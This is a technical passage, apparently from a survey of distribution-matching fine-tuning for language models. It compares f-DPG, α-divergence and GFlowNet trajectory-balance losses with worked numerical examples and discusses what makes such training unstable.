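This has the form of an ordinary policy gradient with −f′(π/p*) in place of the reward, so Go and colleagues call −f′(π/p*) a pseudo-reward and the method f-DPG. The rest of the training loop is the same as in REINFORCE. In the table, w is p*(y)/π(y), and the last three columns give the pseudo-rewards for the first update on the four-answer prompt at β = 1, after subtracting the model's average.

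| Divergence | Pseudo-reward −f′(π/p*) | A | B and C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | w | −0.43 | +0.56 | −0.79 |
| Reverse KL | log w − 1 | −0.40 | +0.60 | −1.40 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + w) − log 2 | −0.21 | +0.28 | −0.47 |
| Total variation | +0.5 if w > 1, −0.5 if w < 1 | −0.45 | +0.55 | −0.45 |

In the scaling that Go and colleagues use, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the sum of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. By the identity derived earlier, f-DPG with the reverse KL is the usual KL-penalized method. Each entry in the reverse-KL row is the reward minus the average reward of 1.40, because the KL penalty is zero at the start.

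The updates in all four rows raise the probabilities of B and C and lower those of A and D. When the model is near the target, the first three are nearly interchangeable, because each centred pseudo-reward is roughly proportional to w − 1 (with half the slope for Jensen–Shannon). The choice of divergence matters when the model is far from the target or cannot represent it. Two extreme cases are when C's probability has fallen to one in a million while its target is still 0.234, and when the model gives an answer that the target excludes altogether.

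| Divergence | Pseudo-reward of the nearly lost C | Pseudo-reward of an excluded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 234,000 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | 11.4 | −∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 11.7 | −0.69 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The average push on C is its pseudo-reward times the probability of sampling it. This is 0.23 under the forward KL and about 0.00001 or less under the other three. Only the forward KL keeps pushing an answer's probability back up however rare the answer becomes. But if the model samples only from itself, that push comes as one very large correction in every million draws. With the reference model as the proposal, C appears in 15 percent of draws and its coefficient is about 1.6. The forward KL therefore needs a suitable proposal to recover lost answers in practice.

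The second column shows why the forward KL makes a limited model spread out. An answer that the target excludes gets a pseudo-reward of 0, only 1 below the average, while a good answer that the model rarely produces can get an arbitrarily large bonus. The reverse KL gives excluded answers an infinite penalty, so a developer cannot use it with a filtered target without modification. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has a bounded penalty for excluded answers, and its bonus for good answers that the model rarely produces grows only logarithmically.

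Total variation has the steadiest coefficients, but it needs an accurate estimate of Z. An error in Z only rescales the forward KL gradient, and under the reverse KL it adds a constant that the baseline removes. The total variation coefficient depends on whether w is above or below 1. If the estimate of Z is 20 percent too low, every w comes out 25 percent too high. Any model whose probability for every answer is less than 1.25 times the target's then gets a coefficient of +0.5 on every answer. The baseline cancels these equal coefficients, and training stops before the model reaches p*.

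For divergences other than the forward KL, the average pseudo-reward changes during training, so the baseline has to be re-estimated throughout. Go and colleagues use the average pseudo-reward of the samples as the baseline. In their experiments, no divergence was best on every task, although Jensen–Shannon often did well.

### A dial between forward and reverse KL

Kruszewski and colleagues turn the choice of divergence into a single number. The α-divergence uses f(t) = (t^α − αt − (1 − α))/(α(α − 1)), which gives the pseudo-reward

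R(y) = ((p*(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α).

At α = 0 this is p*/π − 1, the coefficient of the original DPG. As α approaches 1, it becomes log(p*/π), the coefficient for the reverse KL. At α = 0.5 it is 2(√(p*/π) − 1), and the divergence is proportional to the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. The exponent 1 − α determines how strongly the coefficient responds when the model underproduces an answer. If p*/π is 10,000, then (p*/π)^(1−α) is 10,000 at α = 0, 100 at α = 0.5 and about 2.5 at α = 0.9.

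With a filtered target, the gradient approaches REINFORCE on the verifier's score as α approaches 1. A wrong answer has p* = 0, so its ratio p*/π is 0 and stays 0 when raised to any positive power. A correct answer has a positive ratio, which approaches 1 as the power approaches 0. So (p*/π)^(1−α) approaches v(y), which is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The baseline absorbs the constant −1, and the factor 1/(1 − α), which Kruszewski and colleagues drop, only changes the learning rate.

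Suppose the verifier accepts B and C, with a target ratio of 2:1 between them, and the model has nearly collapsed onto B. It answers B 97 percent of the time and A, C and D 1 percent each. The table shows the pseudo-rewards without the factor 1/(1 − α), after subtracting the model's average.

| α | B | C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.31 | +32.3 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.03 | +4.91 | −0.86 |
| 0.9 | +0.01 | +0.47 | −0.95 |
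| 0.99 | +0.02 | +0.06 | −0.98 |
| Limit as α approaches 1 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.98 |

At α = 0 and α = 0.5, the update lowers the probability of B, even though B is correct, because B already exceeds its target share of two thirds. From α = 0.9, the update raises it. As α approaches 1, B and C get the same pseudo-reward of 0.02 (the verifier's reward of 1 minus the success rate of 0.98), so the update no longer favours the rarer answer.

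For every α below 1, a fully flexible model trained to the optimum still reaches p*, but the pull towards the right proportions among correct answers weakens as α approaches 1. At α = 0.99, C's advantage over B is only 0.04, while correct and wrong answers differ by about 1, and sampling noise can easily hide so small a difference. Before rescaling, a wrong answer at α = 0.99 gets −100 and a correct one gets roughly log(p*/π). These values are close to the KL-penalized reward divided by β in the usual objective with a temperature of β = 0.01. An α just below 1 therefore protects diversity about as weakly as a very small β does.

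Kruszewski and colleagues also cap the pseudo-reward and use its average over the other samples for the same prompt as the baseline. On theorem proving in Lean, models trained with low values of α proved the most theorems when given many attempts, while those trained with high values had the best accuracy per attempt.

α can change during training. In *APO* (2025), Wang starts near the forward KL and moves towards the reverse KL only while the model is both confident and improving, falling back if its reward stalls. In the numbering used here, which is the reverse of Wang's, the schedule runs from 0.1 to at most 0.65. Values above about 0.7 consistently made entropy collapse without a clear gain in reward. Another version picks α at each step to keep the effective sample size at half the group, or four of eight answers.

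Wang reports results competitive with GRPO for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school competition mathematics. The experiment differs from the one with a moving α that Kruszewski and colleagues proposed, because Wang's reference is the model from the previous iteration and the target covers only the eight answers sampled for each prompt. The target therefore moves with the model, and successive updates compound the tilt, as repeated regression does.

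## GFlowNet fine-tuning and the trajectory balance loss

To learn from another model's samples, distributional policy gradient needs the probability that model gave each sample, and the resulting importance weights can be enormous. GFlowNet fine-tuning doesn't need these weights because it treats training as a regression. Every possible answer has a correct log-probability, and the loss measures how far the model's log-probability is from it.

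### Flow through partial answers

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each possible object with probability proportional to a given nonnegative reward. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proposed GFlowNets in 2021 for designing molecules, where a chemist wants many different candidates to test. In *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) compare the reward to water that enters at the empty object and divides wherever the sampler has a choice. The amount that drains out at each finished object equals that object's reward.

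In language-model fine-tuning, the states, or partial objects, are the beginnings of answers, and the "reward" is the unnormalized target P(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). In the four-answer example, suppose A and B start with the token u, while C and D start with the token v. At β = 1, P is 1.359, 2.217, 1.108 and 0.050 for the four answers. The flow through u is 1.359 + 2.217 = 3.576, and the flow through v is 1.158. Their sum, 4.734, is the flow through the empty answer, which equals Z. A sampler that chooses tokens in proportion to flow picks u with probability 3.576/4.734 = 0.755 and then A with probability 1.359/3.576 = 0.380. The product is 0.287, which is A's target probability.

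With real text, these sums have far too many terms to compute, so GFlowNet training looks for a model that satisfies equations which hold only if the flows are right. Detailed balance is the equation for a single step from state s to state s′:

F(s) · π(s′|s) = F(s′) · π_B(s|s′),

where F is the flow through a state, and the backward policy π_B gives the probability that s′ was reached from s. The backward policy is needed because many objects can be built in several orders. If a sampler may add letters at either end of a string, it can build "cat" in four ways, and a string of k letters in 2^(k−1) ways. A sampler that rewarded each way in full would produce long strings too often, in proportion to their reward times the number of ways to build them. The backward policy divides each object's reward among its construction paths.

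Multiplying the detailed balance equations along a whole path cancels all the intermediate flows and leaves the trajectory balance equation:

Z · π(s₁|s₀) · … · π(y|s_n−1) = P(y) · π_B(s_n−1|y) · … · π_B(s₀|s₁).

Malkin and colleagues turned this equation into a training loss in 2022 by taking the logarithm of both sides and squaring the difference.

### The loss for text

A language model writes from left to right, so each answer has exactly one construction path and each prefix has exactly one predecessor. Every backward probability is therefore 1. The trajectory balance loss becomes

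L(y) = δ(y)², with δ(y) = log Z + log π(y) − log P(y).

The gap δ(y) equals log(π(y)/p*(y)), so it is positive when the model produces an answer too often and negative when it produces it too rarely. At the start of training, π = π_ref, so the reference probabilities cancel and the gap is log Z − r(y)/β. In the example at β = 1, log Z is 1.555.

| Answer | log π | log P | Gap δ | Loss δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
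| A | −0.693 | 0.307 | +0.55 | 0.31 |
| B | −1.204 | 0.796 | −0.45 | 0.20 |
| C | −1.897 | 0.103 | −0.45 | 0.20 |
| D | −2.996 | −2.996 | +1.55 | 2.42 |

The gap for A means the model produces it e^0.55, or about 1.74, times as often as it should. D has the largest loss because the model produces it almost five times as often as it should. If every gap is zero, π(y) equals the target P(y)/Z for every answer.

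### Two ways to estimate Z

The original method learns log Z as an extra parameter. Gradient descent raises the estimate when the average gap is negative and lowers it when the gap is positive. On the model's own samples, the estimate that minimizes the loss is the average of log P(y) − log π(y), which equals log Z − KL(π‖p*). In the example, this average starts at 1.40, below the true log Z of 1.555, and reaches it only when the model matches the target. With many prompts, a second network has to predict a separate log Z for each one.

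VarGrad, which Richter and colleagues published in 2020, avoids the extra parameter by drawing several answers to the same prompt and using the batch average of log P(y) − log π(y) as log Z. The loss is then the variance of log π(y) − log P(y) within the batch. If the reference model produces A, A, B and C, the average is 1.5 and the gaps are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The gaps always add up to zero, much like scores in GRPO after subtracting the group average. A batch of four B's gives no signal, because its variance is zero however wrong B's probability is.

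### Sub-trajectory balance

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* removes the need for a separate Z by using a language model's ability to stop after any token. If the model stops at prefix s, the answer is s itself, with unnormalized target P(s). The flow that leaves at that point, F(s) · π(stop|s), must equal P(s), so F(s) = P(s)/π(stop|s). P(s) and π(stop|s) are available for every prefix, so no network has to learn the flows.

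Suppose that "The cat slept" has P = 0.02 and the model stops there half the time. Its flow is then 0.04. If the model continues with "soundly" with probability 0.3, it sends 0.012 onwards. But if the longer sentence has P = 0.006 and a stopping probability of 0.6, its flow is only 0.010. The two figures should match, and the loss penalizes the squared logarithm of their ratio, log 1.2 = 0.18. Sub-trajectory balance does this for every pair of prefixes of the sampled answer, with neighbouring prefixes giving a form of detailed balance:

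L(y) = Σ_{i<j} (log F(s_i) + log π(s_j|s_i) − log F(s_j))², with F(s) = P(s)/π(stop|s).

An answer of 20 tokens has 210 such pairs of prefixes. A mistake near the end of an answer affects only the pairs that span it, so the loss identifies the wrong tokens more precisely than a single gap for the whole answer can. However, the loss needs a positive score for every prefix. This suits targets made from a language model's own probabilities, which are positive for any text. A verifier would give most unfinished answers a score of 0, whose logarithm is undefined.

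### Learning from stored and outside samples

The correct value of log π(y) doesn't depend on where y came from. If the model is flexible enough, the same π makes the loss zero on samples from any distribution that covers every answer the target can produce. *Amortizing intractable inference* draws each batch from the current model, the current model at a different sampling temperature, and a replay buffer of earlier samples.

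In the earlier case of the nearly lost answer, suppose C's probability has fallen to one in a million at β = 1, so its gap is −12.4. On the model's own samples, the average push on C is 12.4 times one in a million. If a tenth of each batch consists of stored copies of C, the push is about 1.2, which is 100,000 times stronger. Unlike the squared gap, importance weights would also require each source's probability of producing C, which is unknown for a solution written by a person and hard to track for a buffer that several old models have filled.

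Stored samples therefore help most when successes are rare, when scoring takes a lot of time or compute, or when the machines that generate answers lag behind the machines that train on them. But they can't replace fresh samples. If the buffer contains only A and B, the VarGrad loss is zero whenever A is 0.61 times as likely as B. A model that answers A 19 percent of the time, B 31 percent and the bad answer D 50 percent meets this condition. Fresh samples would soon include D, and the loss would rise above zero.

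Errors in Z also do more harm off-policy. They add the same constant to every gap, and the constant's effect on the gradient averages out on the model's own samples, as any baseline's does, but not on stored samples. An estimate of log Z that is too low pushes up the probability of everything in the buffer, as ordinary supervised fine-tuning would, while one that is too high pushes it all down and moves probability to text outside the buffer. VarGrad avoids this because its gaps add up to zero in every batch.

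Replay can also correct the opposite of mode collapse, in which a model samples low-reward objects too often. Shen and colleagues found this failure when they tested GFlowNets on biochemical design tasks small enough to list every possible object, which let them compare samples with the exact target. The samples' average reward started well below the target's average and, in some cases, never reached it in tens of thousands of training rounds. Shen and colleagues also cite an earlier molecule experiment in which the slope of log-probability against log-reward was 0.58, so an object with ten times the reward was only about 3.8 times as likely.

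Their remedy reserves a fixed share of each replay batch for the highest-reward objects seen so far. Combined with two other changes, it improved sample efficiency up to tenfold. Those networks started from random parameters, whereas a language model starts at π_ref, which already avoids most bad text, so it probably needs the remedy less. The diagnostic still applies. In the four-answer example, the target's average reward at β = 1 is 1.69, so a model that settles at 1.5 has not finished learning, and one that settles at 1.9 has overshot.

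### Equivalence with regularized reinforcement learning

Despite the different vocabulary, GFlowNet losses for text are closely related to the usual KL-penalized objective. The gradient of δ²/2 for one answer is δ(y) · ∇log π(y). Averaged over the model's own answers, this is

Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y)/p*(y)) · ∇log π(y) = Σ_y log(π(y)/p*(y)) · ∇π(y) = ∇KL(π‖p*).

The last step uses Σ_y ∇π(y) = 0. On the model's own samples, trajectory balance therefore gives the same average update as minimizing reverse KL, which is equivalent to maximizing reward with a KL penalty. For a table model that starts at π_ref with β = 1, the update changes the scores of A, B, C and D by −0.20, +0.18, +0.09 and −0.07. Each change is π(y) · (r(y) − 1.40), which is the reward-maximization update with the average reward, 1.40, as its baseline.

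Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*. In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, the model maximizes its reward plus the entropy of its choices. The optimal policy is the GFlowNet's policy if the entropy has weight 1, the reward for finishing an object is log P(y), and the reward for each intermediate step is the logarithm of its backward probability. The value of each state, meaning the reward plus entropy that the policy can still expect from there, is then the logarithm of the state's flow. For text, each backward probability is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the only reward is log P(y).

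Trajectory balance then corresponds to policy gradient with log Z as the baseline. Detailed balance corresponds to soft Q-learning, which learns the value of each next step. Sub-trajectory balance corresponds to path consistency learning, a 2017 method that requires the values at any two points on a path to differ by the reward and entropy collected between them. Deleu's doctoral thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2024), covers each of these correspondences.

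Earlier comparisons had suggested that reinforcement learning was worse than GFlowNets at sampling in proportion to reward. Tiapkin and colleagues argue that this was because those experiments used entropy weights other than 1 and gave no intermediate rewards, so the algorithms converged to the wrong distribution. When they corrected both, an existing algorithm called Munchausen DQN matched or beat the GFlowNet losses on several tasks and found more distinct high-reward molecules than any of them. Shen and colleagues likewise argue that GFlowNets are mainly novel for objects that can be built in many ways, which does not apply to text generated left to right.

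A GFlowNet loss by itself therefore doesn't guarantee better coverage than the KL-penalized objective with the same β. Comparisons with PPO often change the target as well as the loss. In *Amortizing intractable inference*, for example, a model learned to produce nearly uniform random integers with GFlowNet fine-tuning but kept its original skew with PPO. However, the PPO reward was the same for every valid number, so it didn't favor a uniform distribution. The GFlowNet loss does add the ability to train on any samples. Its updates also vanish at the optimum, but so do those of a KL-penalized policy gradient with the penalty in the reward and a suitable baseline.

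### A loss for every divergence

Since the squared gap has the gradient of reverse KL, a different function of the gap might have the gradient of another divergence. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, show that this works for every f-divergence. Their loss is

L_f(δ) = ∫ from 0 to δ of (f′(e^t) − f′(1)) dt.

The slope of the loss at δ is f′(π/p*) − f′(1), which is the pseudo-reward of f-DPG, negated, plus a constant. On the model's own samples, the average gradient therefore equals the gradient of the chosen f-divergence. Because f is convex, the loss is also convex in δ with its minimum at zero, so training on samples from other sources still leads a flexible model to p*. For four cases, the table shows how hard the loss pushes D down at the start of training (δ = 1.55) and how hard it pushes C up when C has almost disappeared (δ = −12.4).

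| Divergence | α | Loss | Push on overproduced D | Push on nearly lost C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0 | δ + e^−δ − 1 | −0.79 | +234,000 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.5 | 2δ + 4e^(−δ/2) − 4 | −1.08 | +966 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | δ²/2 | −1.55 | +12.4 |
| Pearson χ² | 2 | e^δ − δ − 1 | −3.73 | +1.0 |

These pushes apply each time the answer is in a batch. A low α mainly corrects answers the model samples too rarely, as in f-DPG, while the Pearson loss mainly corrects answers it samples too often. The forward KL loss produces huge corrections, as distributional policy gradient does, so training would be erratic if the buffer were full of answers the model had almost stopped producing.

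Conversely, any smooth, strictly convex loss on the gap corresponds to some f-divergence. Replacing the square with a function less sensitive to outliers therefore also changes which divergence the model minimizes when it trains on its own samples. When it trains on stored samples, the gradient no longer matches that divergence, and the choice of samples affects which errors the model corrects first.

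The batch estimate of log Z also depends on the loss, because Fawkes and Hartford choose the constant that minimizes the loss over the batch. For reverse KL, this constant is the average that VarGrad uses. For forward KL, it is the logarithm of the average of P(y)/π(y), and for total variation, it is the median of log P(y) − log π(y).

### Grids, molecules and digits

The first test by Fawkes and Hartford uses a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The sampler starts in one corner, moves one cell at a time along either axis, and may stop anywhere. Four regions near the corners have rewards up to about 2,500 times the reward of the space between them, so the sampler has to cross cells with very little reward to find a new region. Samplers trained with the forward KL and Hellinger losses found all four regions and fitted the target faster than those trained with standard trajectory balance. The sampler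 trained with the Pearson loss stayed in the first region it found. Results were similar when training used only the model's own samples.

The molecule experiments use SynFlowNet, a GFlowNet that assembles molecules chemists could plausibly synthesize. The reward is predicted activity against three proteins. Extreme values of α made training unstable here, so the comparison covers 0.75 and 1.2, on either side of standard trajectory balance (α = 1). With α = 0.75 the molecules were more diverse, and with α = 1.2 the model collapsed onto a few high-reward ones. Raising α from 0.75 to 1.2 during training gave a higher proportion of high-reward molecules than standard trajectory balance in five of six comparisons, and often more diversity too.

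This comes close to the experiment that Kruszewski and colleagues proposed for separating the effect of the training path from that of the final objective. The annealed and fixed runs both ended at α = 1.2, but only the fixed runs collapsed, so the path mattered in this setting. The result may not transfer to language models, and a schedule that starts at α = 0.75 never comes near the forward KL. A higher proportion of high-reward molecules also doesn't prove a better fit to p*, because a model can produce a higher proportion of them than p* does.

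A third test fine-tuned an image generator for handwritten digits to draw only even or only odd digits. For even digits, the model trained with standard trajectory balance drew too many 0s and 6s. Other losses spread the digits more evenly, and annealing α again gave the best compromise between reward and coverage.

### Kimi's squared loss

A close relative of trajectory balance has already trained large commercial models. The technical reports for Kimi K1.5 and K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describe a loss that, in the notation used here, is the batch average of

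(β · log(π(y)/π_old(y)) + r̄ − r(y))²,

where π_old is the model that generated the samples and r̄ is the average reward of the batch. Fawkes and Hartford point out that this is the VarGrad loss with the gap multiplied by β and r̄ standing in for β log Z. The substitution is exact when π = π_old, and it spares the developer from computing the new model's probabilities for the whole batch before taking a step. It becomes less accurate as the model moves. For the four answers at β = 1, r̄ is 1.40 on average, and the probabilities that would make every term zero add up to 1.17 instead of 1. Small steps keep this error small.

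The bigger difference from GFlowNet fine-tuning is that the reference π_old changes as the model trains, so the effective temperature keeps falling, as in repeated reward-weighted regression. Kimi's method therefore gradually maximizes reward instead of aiming at a fixed p*. Its results are still good evidence that a squared loss on log-probabilities works at scale.

### Language models with delayed samples

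Fawkes and Hartford also tested their losses on four language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, three from the Qwen2.5 family and one OLMo 2. They trained the models for 300 steps on school and competition mathematics with a verifier, using 16 sampled answers per problem. The answers always came from a copy of the model 50 steps old. Standard GRPO didn't work with this delay, so the baseline was a heavily tuned PPO loss with clipping and no KL penalty. Its results were inconsistent across models, while the f-trajectory balance losses trained stably without clipping or importance weights. The stability comes from the loss and the rest of the setup together, so it can't be credited to the choice of divergence.

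Models trained using a loss with a higher α earned more reward but had lower entropy. The entropy differences also appeared on competition problems and medical questions that the models had not trained on, although all the models scored very poorly on both.

These runs used β = 0.001 and, to avoid numerical overflow, multiplied the gap by β before applying each loss. A hundredfold change in an answer's probability relative to the reference then moves the scaled gap by only 0.005, while a correct and a wrong answer differ by 1. All correct answers to a problem therefore get almost the same push, and none of the losses does much for the rarer ones. As in Zhang and Ba's analysis of zero temperature, the losses differ mainly in how much weight they give each problem. If one of 16 answers is correct, the push on it is 1.45 under the forward KL loss, 0.94 under reverse KL and 0.62 under Pearson.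 If 15 are correct, the push on each correct answer is 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10, respectively. The forward KL loss concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves, which probably explains much of the difference in entropy. The experiments measured entropy and reward, but did not test whether a larger β would preserve more distinct correct solutions.

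## How training becomes unstable and what steadies it

In theory, every loss described so far leads a flexible model to p*, but training can diverge, stall, or drift towards another distribution before reaching it. Much of the trouble comes from two quantities that ordinary reward maximization doesn't need, the ratio p*/π and the partition function Z. Most remedies steady training by matching the target less exactly.

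### Very large corrections

With the forward KL and the α-divergences near it, one rare answer can outweigh the rest of a batch. Kruszewski and colleagues trained on 512 answers per step, four for each of 128 problems. At α = 0, one correct proof with a coefficient of 9,999, as in the earlier example, would account for about 95 percent of the update. Most of the other 511 coefficients lie between −1 and 1. In the training logs, the gradient norm stays low for many steps and then jumps, often just before the average reward drops.

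The team reports that its method, α-DPG, is unstable at α of about 0.5 and below unless the developer limits these coefficients. It therefore uses

min((p*(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, M), with M = 10.

How often this cap matters depends on α. When the target is filtered and the model still equals π_ref, the ratio is 1/Z for every correct answer, so the cap affects all correct answers to a problem if Z is low enough.

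| α | Ratio p*/π above which the cap applies | Reference success rate below which it applies at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 9.1% |
| 0.25 | 24 | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 121 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 26 billion | practically never |

On a problem below the threshold, each correct answer gets 10 and each wrong one gets −1. This is reward maximization with a rescaled verifier score, so the most likely correct answers gain the most probability at first. At α = 0, the correction towards the reference proportions begins only when the model solves the problem over about 9 percent of the time.

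The cap does more harm when an answer has almost disappeared. In the earlier example, where C's probability has fallen to one in a million, the cap reduces the average push on C from 0.23 to 0.00001, about the same as under the reverse KL. The cap therefore removes most of the forward KL's ability to recover lost answers. It doesn't move the optimum of a flexible model, because every ratio is 1 at π = p*, far below the cap. But results for capped training at α = 0 don't show what the pure forward KL would do.

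Khalifa and colleagues sampled from a separate proposal, which keeps the ratios moderate without a cap. Kruszewski and colleagues capped the ratios instead to avoid keeping a second copy of the model in memory. Many developers also limit the norm of the whole gradient, which shortens the step but doesn't change its direction. A batch dominated by one answer therefore still trains the model almost entirely on that answer.

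### Poor estimates of Z

If 1 percent of the reference model's answers are correct, 16 samples contain no correct answer 85 percent of the time (0.99^16). When they do contain one, the estimate of Z is at least 1/16, about six times the true value of 0.01. Even 128 samples contain no correct answer 28 percent of the time.

An estimate of zero would make the ratio p*/π undefined, so Kruszewski and colleagues never let Z fall below 0.0001. This floor can be far from the true value. If the true Z is 1 percent, using the floor makes every ratio 100 times too high. Once the model solves the problem every time, in exactly the reference proportions, each correct answer should have a ratio of 1. The calculation gives 100 instead, and at α = 0 the cap gives all of these answers the same coefficient of 10. Training on this problem is then plain reward maximization until the developer corrects the estimate.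 At α = 0, any estimate more than 11 times too low has this effect. In the logs, the share of capped answers stays high even though the success rate has risen. When the true Z is below the floor, the ratios come out too small and the problem has less influence on training than it should.

In their main runs, Kruszewski and colleagues instead estimated Z at each step from the four answers they had just sampled for the problem. If all four are wrong, the coefficients are equal, the baseline cancels them, and the problem contributes nothing to that step. If at least one is correct, each ratio is an answer's weight divided by the group's average weight. No ratio can exceed 4, because the average includes the answer's own weight. The cap of 10 would then never apply, and the warning about small α presumably concerns a Z that comes from other samples. The batch estimate that Fawkes and Hartford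 pair with the forward KL loss has the same property, so with 16 answers the upward push on any one of them is at most 15. This limit has the same drawback as a cap, because a lone correct answer in a group of four has a ratio of 4 whether the model produces it four times or a million times too rarely.

The one direct comparison found no clear benefit from drawing more samples, although more should help. Kruszewski and colleagues computed Z in advance from 128 reference answers per problem, and the resulting models did about as well as those trained with four fresh answers. Their starting model already proved test theorems in 55 percent of attempts, though, so four answers were enough for a typical problem, and the comparison shows little about problems the model solves 1 percent of the time. Precomputing Z for about 10,000 training problems also takes about 1.3 million answers, while the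 whole training run generated about 102,000. But the run visited each problem fewer than three times, so a problem whose success rate stayed at 1 percent would have had a 90 percent chance of never producing a correct answer.

The GFlowNet approach can learn log Z during training, but the learned value can lag behind the model. *Proof Flow* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used trajectory balance to train a small model to write Lean proofs, while a linear layer learned to predict log Z for each theorem from the model's hidden state. Common optimizers such as Adam move each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step. At *Proof Flow*'s learning rate of 0.0001, a single parameter would need about 15,000 steps to get from 0 to 1.555, the true log Z in the four-answer example at β = 1, but the run lasted 2,000 steps. A linear layer adapts faster because many weights change together, but its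 best prediction also shifts as the model trains.

When log Z lags, it adds the same error to every gap δ for a prompt. In the logs, the average gap moves away from zero while the spread between answers stays about the same. Giving log Z its own, larger learning rate reduces the lag. VarGrad removes the lag by computing log Z from the current batch, but it needs several answers per prompt at every step.

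### Small β and the tempered loss

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005, the weight exp(r/β) can reach e^200, or about 10^87. This is too large for the usual 32-bit format, which goes up to about e^89, and for the 16-bit format that Kruszewski and colleagues used for training, which goes up to about e^11. The exponential should therefore be computed in a wider format. Overflow shows up in the logs as infinite or undefined losses.

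Clipping the exponential is a poor fix for graded rewards. Fawkes and Hartford point out that with a limit of e^20, training treats all rewards above 0.1 the same. The same limit does little harm with a verifier that gives only two reward values, because a correct answer would still have about 485 million times the weight of an equally likely wrong one. Developers can avoid overflow without changing p* by subtracting the highest reward in the group before exponentiating. But the weights remain very unequal, because a reward difference of 0.05 still changes them by a factor of 22,000.

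The squared loss works with logarithms and doesn't overflow so easily, but its gaps become huge. In the prime-number prompt at β = 0.005, with the batch average as log Z and samples in the reference proportions, the gaps start at −60 for the three primes and +140 for 15. Fawkes and Hartford therefore use a tempered loss, which multiplies the gap by β before applying the loss function and then divides the result by β:

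L̃(δ) = L_f(β · δ)/β.

The scaled gaps are −0.3 and +0.7. Reversing their signs gives the rewards minus their average of 0.7, as in GRPO without further scaling. A gap of zero still minimizes the loss, so the optimum of a flexible model stays the same.

The price is that tempering almost erases the choice of divergence. The slope of the α-divergence loss is (e^((α−1)δ) − 1)/(α − 1). Putting β · δ in place of δ gives exactly β times the slope of another member of the family, with

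α′ = 1 − β · (1 − α).

At β = 0.005, the tempered forward KL loss (α = 0) equals the ordinary loss for α = 0.995, multiplied by a constant. The Pearson loss (α = 2) becomes the one for α = 1.005. Both are close to the reverse KL (α = 1), so tempering the forward KL at a small β removes most of the protection it gives rare answers. Modest changes in the reward temperature can also determine whether training succeeds. One remedy is a second stage that uses ordinary maximum likelihood to fit the model to high-reward samples from the first.

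### Stale samples and replay

Parshakova and colleagues found that on-policy distributional policy gradient had trouble converging, and they compared this to the instability that PPO limits in ordinary reinforcement learning. Sampling from a proposal distribution that stays fixed between replacements worked much better, but the samples become outdated as the model trains.

*Proof Flow* shows the risk of training on older samples. Ho and colleagues trained a model with about 350 million parameters on 1,000 theorems from Lean's mathematics library. In one run, each step used either five new proof attempts or older attempts from a replay buffer, with equal probability. The training loss became unstable around episode 1,000 in that run, but not in two runs without replay. The run with replay finished its 2,000 steps in 86 percent of the time the others took, and Ho and colleagues think this speed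 would justify using replay if it could be made stable.

The run doesn't show that stale samples caused the instability, because the second pass through the 1,000 theorems begins at about the same point. The team also says that the models hardly ever wrote syntactically valid proof steps before step 1,000, and its partial-credit reward applies only to valid steps. The scoring of failures suggests one way replay could do damage. A complete proof has a log-reward of 0, while an attempt that ends in a Lean error has −15 or less, depending on its length. Suppose that log Z is near 0, a stored failure has a log-reward of −20, and the model has since lowered the failure's log-probability to −60. The gap is then −40, so the squared loss pushes the failure's log-probability back up 40 times as hard as it pushes up that of a complete proof with a gap of −1. Without replay, the model would almost never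 sample such an attempt again.

The reward also has no reference-model factor, so it has the gibberish problem described earlier for targets based on reward alone. This model writes text byte by byte, and there are about 10^48 strings of 20 bytes. The published formula gives a failure of that length a weight of about 4 × 10^−8, so the 20-byte failures have a combined weight of about 10^40, while a complete proof has a weight of 1. A model that matched this target exactly would almost never finish a proof.

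To steady training, Ho and colleagues capped the gradient norm at 0.5 and added the known correct proof to every batch. Adding correct proofs makes the method more like supervised fine-tuning. In their small test, both methods proved 9 of 20 unseen theorems at their best checkpoints, while the untrained model proved 4. The runs without the added proofs reached 8 and 9.

By contrast, Fawkes and Hartford trained on answers from a copy of the model 50 steps old, and the loss stayed stable. Their samples were never older than that, while a replay buffer can return attempts from much earlier in training. They used 512 sampled answers per step instead of five, a learning rate ten times lower, and a target that included the reference model. They also kept the original weights fixed and trained only small added matrices (LoRA). Any of these differences could explain the result. A squared loss has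 the right minimum even on old samples, but that doesn't guarantee that training will reach it stably.

### Long answers

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so small changes per token add up. If training raises the log-probability of each token in a 4,000-token answer by an average of 0.01 relative to the reference model, the total change is 40 nats. With a verifier and β = 0.2, a correct and a wrong answer differ by only 5 nats, so length affects the gap more than correctness does, and the longest answers produce the largest losses. On the model's own samples, the log-ratio to the reference is positive on average and tends to grow with length, so these losses lower the probability of long answers, and the average length may fall.

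Targets without a reference term have this problem from the first step. For example, if the target is the model's own distribution sharpened with T = 0.5, the starting gap is log Z − log p_LM(y). At an average log-probability of −0.5 nats per token, the gaps for answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens differ by 450 nats.

Length normalization can mean two different things. One version divides the whole gap, including log Z, by the number of tokens n. The loss is still zero only when every gap is zero, so the target stays the same for a flexible model, although an answer ten times as long counts a hundred times less at the same gap. The other version compares averages per token instead of totals and asks for (1/n) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − c, where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. This changes the target to

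π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(n · (r(y)/β − c)).

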